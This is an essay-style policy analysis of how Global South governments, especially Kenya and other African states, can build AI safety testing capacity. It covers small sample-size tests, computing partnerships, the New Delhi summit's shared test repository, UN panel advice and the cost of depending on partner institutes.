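A health ministry could run a small safety test on a chatbot in a week. Suppose it will reject a Kiswahili chatbot if more than 5% of its answers are dangerous. It asks 60 typical questions and has nurses read the replies. If none is dangerous, the ministry can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, because a chatbot with a 5% rate would have only a 4.6% chance of giving 60 safe answers in a row (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If two or three are dangerous, the ministry has a reason to pay for a larger test. Sixty questions are too few to reveal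 a danger that appears once in 10,000 conversations.

IDinsight is a research organisation that works with governments. Its *Governing AI* (2026) reports that officials at a roundtable on evaluation, co-hosted by Kenya and The Gambia in Geneva in July 2026, wanted to know how to judge the systems they were buying. IDinsight recommends following a service after its launch through measures such as how often staff override the AI, which a ministry can collect without a computing cluster. The AI Security Institute's account of the Network's guidance names the institutes that wrote it but no government that has used it, so the guidance's effect is still hard to judge.

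*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the institutes monitor frontier dangers, such as biological and cyber risks, while the most consequential gap in the Global South is scrutiny of systems already in use. The paper weakens its case by mistakenly attributing the *International AI Safety Report* to the Network, and it overlooks how far the joint exercises dealt with fraud and privacy in ordinary use. But it is right that a country can need two quite different abilities. Testing a clinic's chatbot takes nurses and local records, while finding out whether a new model can break into the clinic's computer network takes specialists, computing power and access to the model.

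### Staff exchanges and shared computing

Working beside experienced evaluators can teach things that are hard to learn from a manual, such as how to recognise a broken test environment. *Safer together* calls staff exchanges crucial for passing on knowledge. However, the best-known promise of a staff exchange is between two rich countries, in the UK government's 2024 *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. The October 2026 renewal uses weaker wording, which is no evidence that anyone has taken part in an exchange.

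Most of the new promises for Africa concern computing. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, signed a partnership whose stated priority is access to computing (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). The UNDP and the African Development Bank also launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February 2026. Eight months later, a delegation visited the bank to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

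Both programmes mainly promote the use of AI. The computers they fund could also run safety tests, but only if someone reserves time for testing and hires people to do it. Reserving a fixed share, even 1%, would cost the sponsors little and last longer than a company's credits.

### What the India summit and the UN have offered

The New Delhi summit's main offer to evaluators was the Trusted AI Commons. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, describes it as an open repository of tests, red-teaming frameworks and auditing tools, held in several places. The governments behind it recognised that countries broadly agree on principles for responsible AI but differ in the resources and technical support they have to apply them. The Commons is voluntary, as are the two other initiatives CADE lists alongside it, a collection of AI uses for others to copy and a charter on wider access to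 basic AI tools.

These descriptions cover the purpose of the Commons but not who has used it. Nine months after New Delhi, the Paris Declaration's signatories promised their own repository for both findings and tools. A small institute would benefit more from one well-stocked collection than from two that compete for contributions.

The summit included a commitment on testing in under-represented languages. Organisations and governments will work together on the datasets, benchmarks and expertise, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*. This work could supply what open software lacks, but participants can still choose their own tools and methods, so their results may be hard to compare.

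Critics in Africa and elsewhere doubt the whole approach. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (Research ICT Africa, 2026) reports that experts question whether the summit's declaration can change the course of AI governance. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) notes the view that countries in the Global South are still offering their resources and populations to help others' AI grow. A language commitment could have the same result if local speakers supply the test questions and foreign companies keep the results.

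The UN panel's November brief covers AI capacity more broadly. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's advice that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrow ones for particular tasks. The panel thinks data and its governance have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment. This fits what happened in the joint exercises, because a good set of Kiswahili questions and human grades can be used to test many models.

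*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the panel also advises testing models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. Rich countries often skip this step too. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of OECD members have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

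According to Xinhua, the panel expects countries that take these routes to avoid many risks. This is true of risks from a country's own use of AI, but the routes don't prevent attacks by others. A criminal with a frontier model can still hack the tax office of a government that runs only small local models. The government needs warnings from abroad about such attacks, and enough skill at home to act on them.

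### African plans for testing at home

Some African governments and researchers want a larger role in AI safety. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini's new centre is meant to reduce businesses' dependence on outside assessments. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a continental institute for research, testing and training. *Safer together* treats the EU's membership of the Network as a model for regional bodies of this kind. Pooling resources makes sense where a dozen countries share languages and none can afford a full team, but the members would have to agree on whose risks to test first.

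Kenya is also seeking partners of its own. According to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026), it is working with Australia, Britain and others on a declaration about AI safety, with child protection as a particular concern. In September 2026 it signed a declaration with Anthropic that covers responsible AI and research (Whitehead, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, 2026). An agreement with a developer could build Kenya's capacity more than another joint exercise would if it gave the institute direct access to models for testing and freedom to publish its findings.

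### Efficient specialisation or dependence?

The case for the present arrangement is that skilled evaluators are scarce. Singapore already had a platform, and Kenya had people who knew how fraudsters write in Kiswahili. Letting each country do what it did best saved work, and building a second platform in Nairobi would not have improved the tasks.

Adan and colleagues answer that giving countries more resources on the same terms will not make them independent. Whoever sets the categories of harm decides what counts as a danger, and a partner that only contributes to the list may never see its main concern tested. They want every participant to lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. However, ten institutes with ten scoring systems would again produce results that nobody can compare. A common core that everyone scores the same way, plus a separate part for each member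 to control, would keep most of the benefit of both approaches.

A country that divides work with a partner is dependent, rather than just specialised, if it could not manage should the partner stop. Canada and Kenya had similar roles, but Canada has money and an agreement with a developer, Cohere, to fall back on. Kenya may therefore need an arrangement that is only convenient for Canada.

A small reserve of capacity may be the best answer. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that a partner stops sharing its tests. A country with no capacity of its own would need two years to replace them, and each year without tests costs it 10 units. Relying on the partner then has an expected cost of 0.15 × 2 × 10 = 3 units a year, while a full institute costs 4. A small team that keeps copies of the tests and reruns a few of them costs 1 unit and shortens the gap to six months, for a total of

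1 + 0.15 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.75 units.

On these figures, the small team is worth having if the chance of losing the partner is above about 7% a year. Few governments would estimate the chance to be lower than that after September 2026, when Britain's early access to American models depended on the White House for weeks.

Kenya's role looks like specialisation if the leading institutes offered it the chance to run models and it declined. Which description fits also depends on whether the lead rotates and whether Kenya may keep and reuse the tasks it built. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to keep or reuse them, and no published terms for its access. The Kenyan institute could check this most directly by running its ten fraud tasks on a current open model, on computers it controls, and publishing the results without waiting for Singapore.
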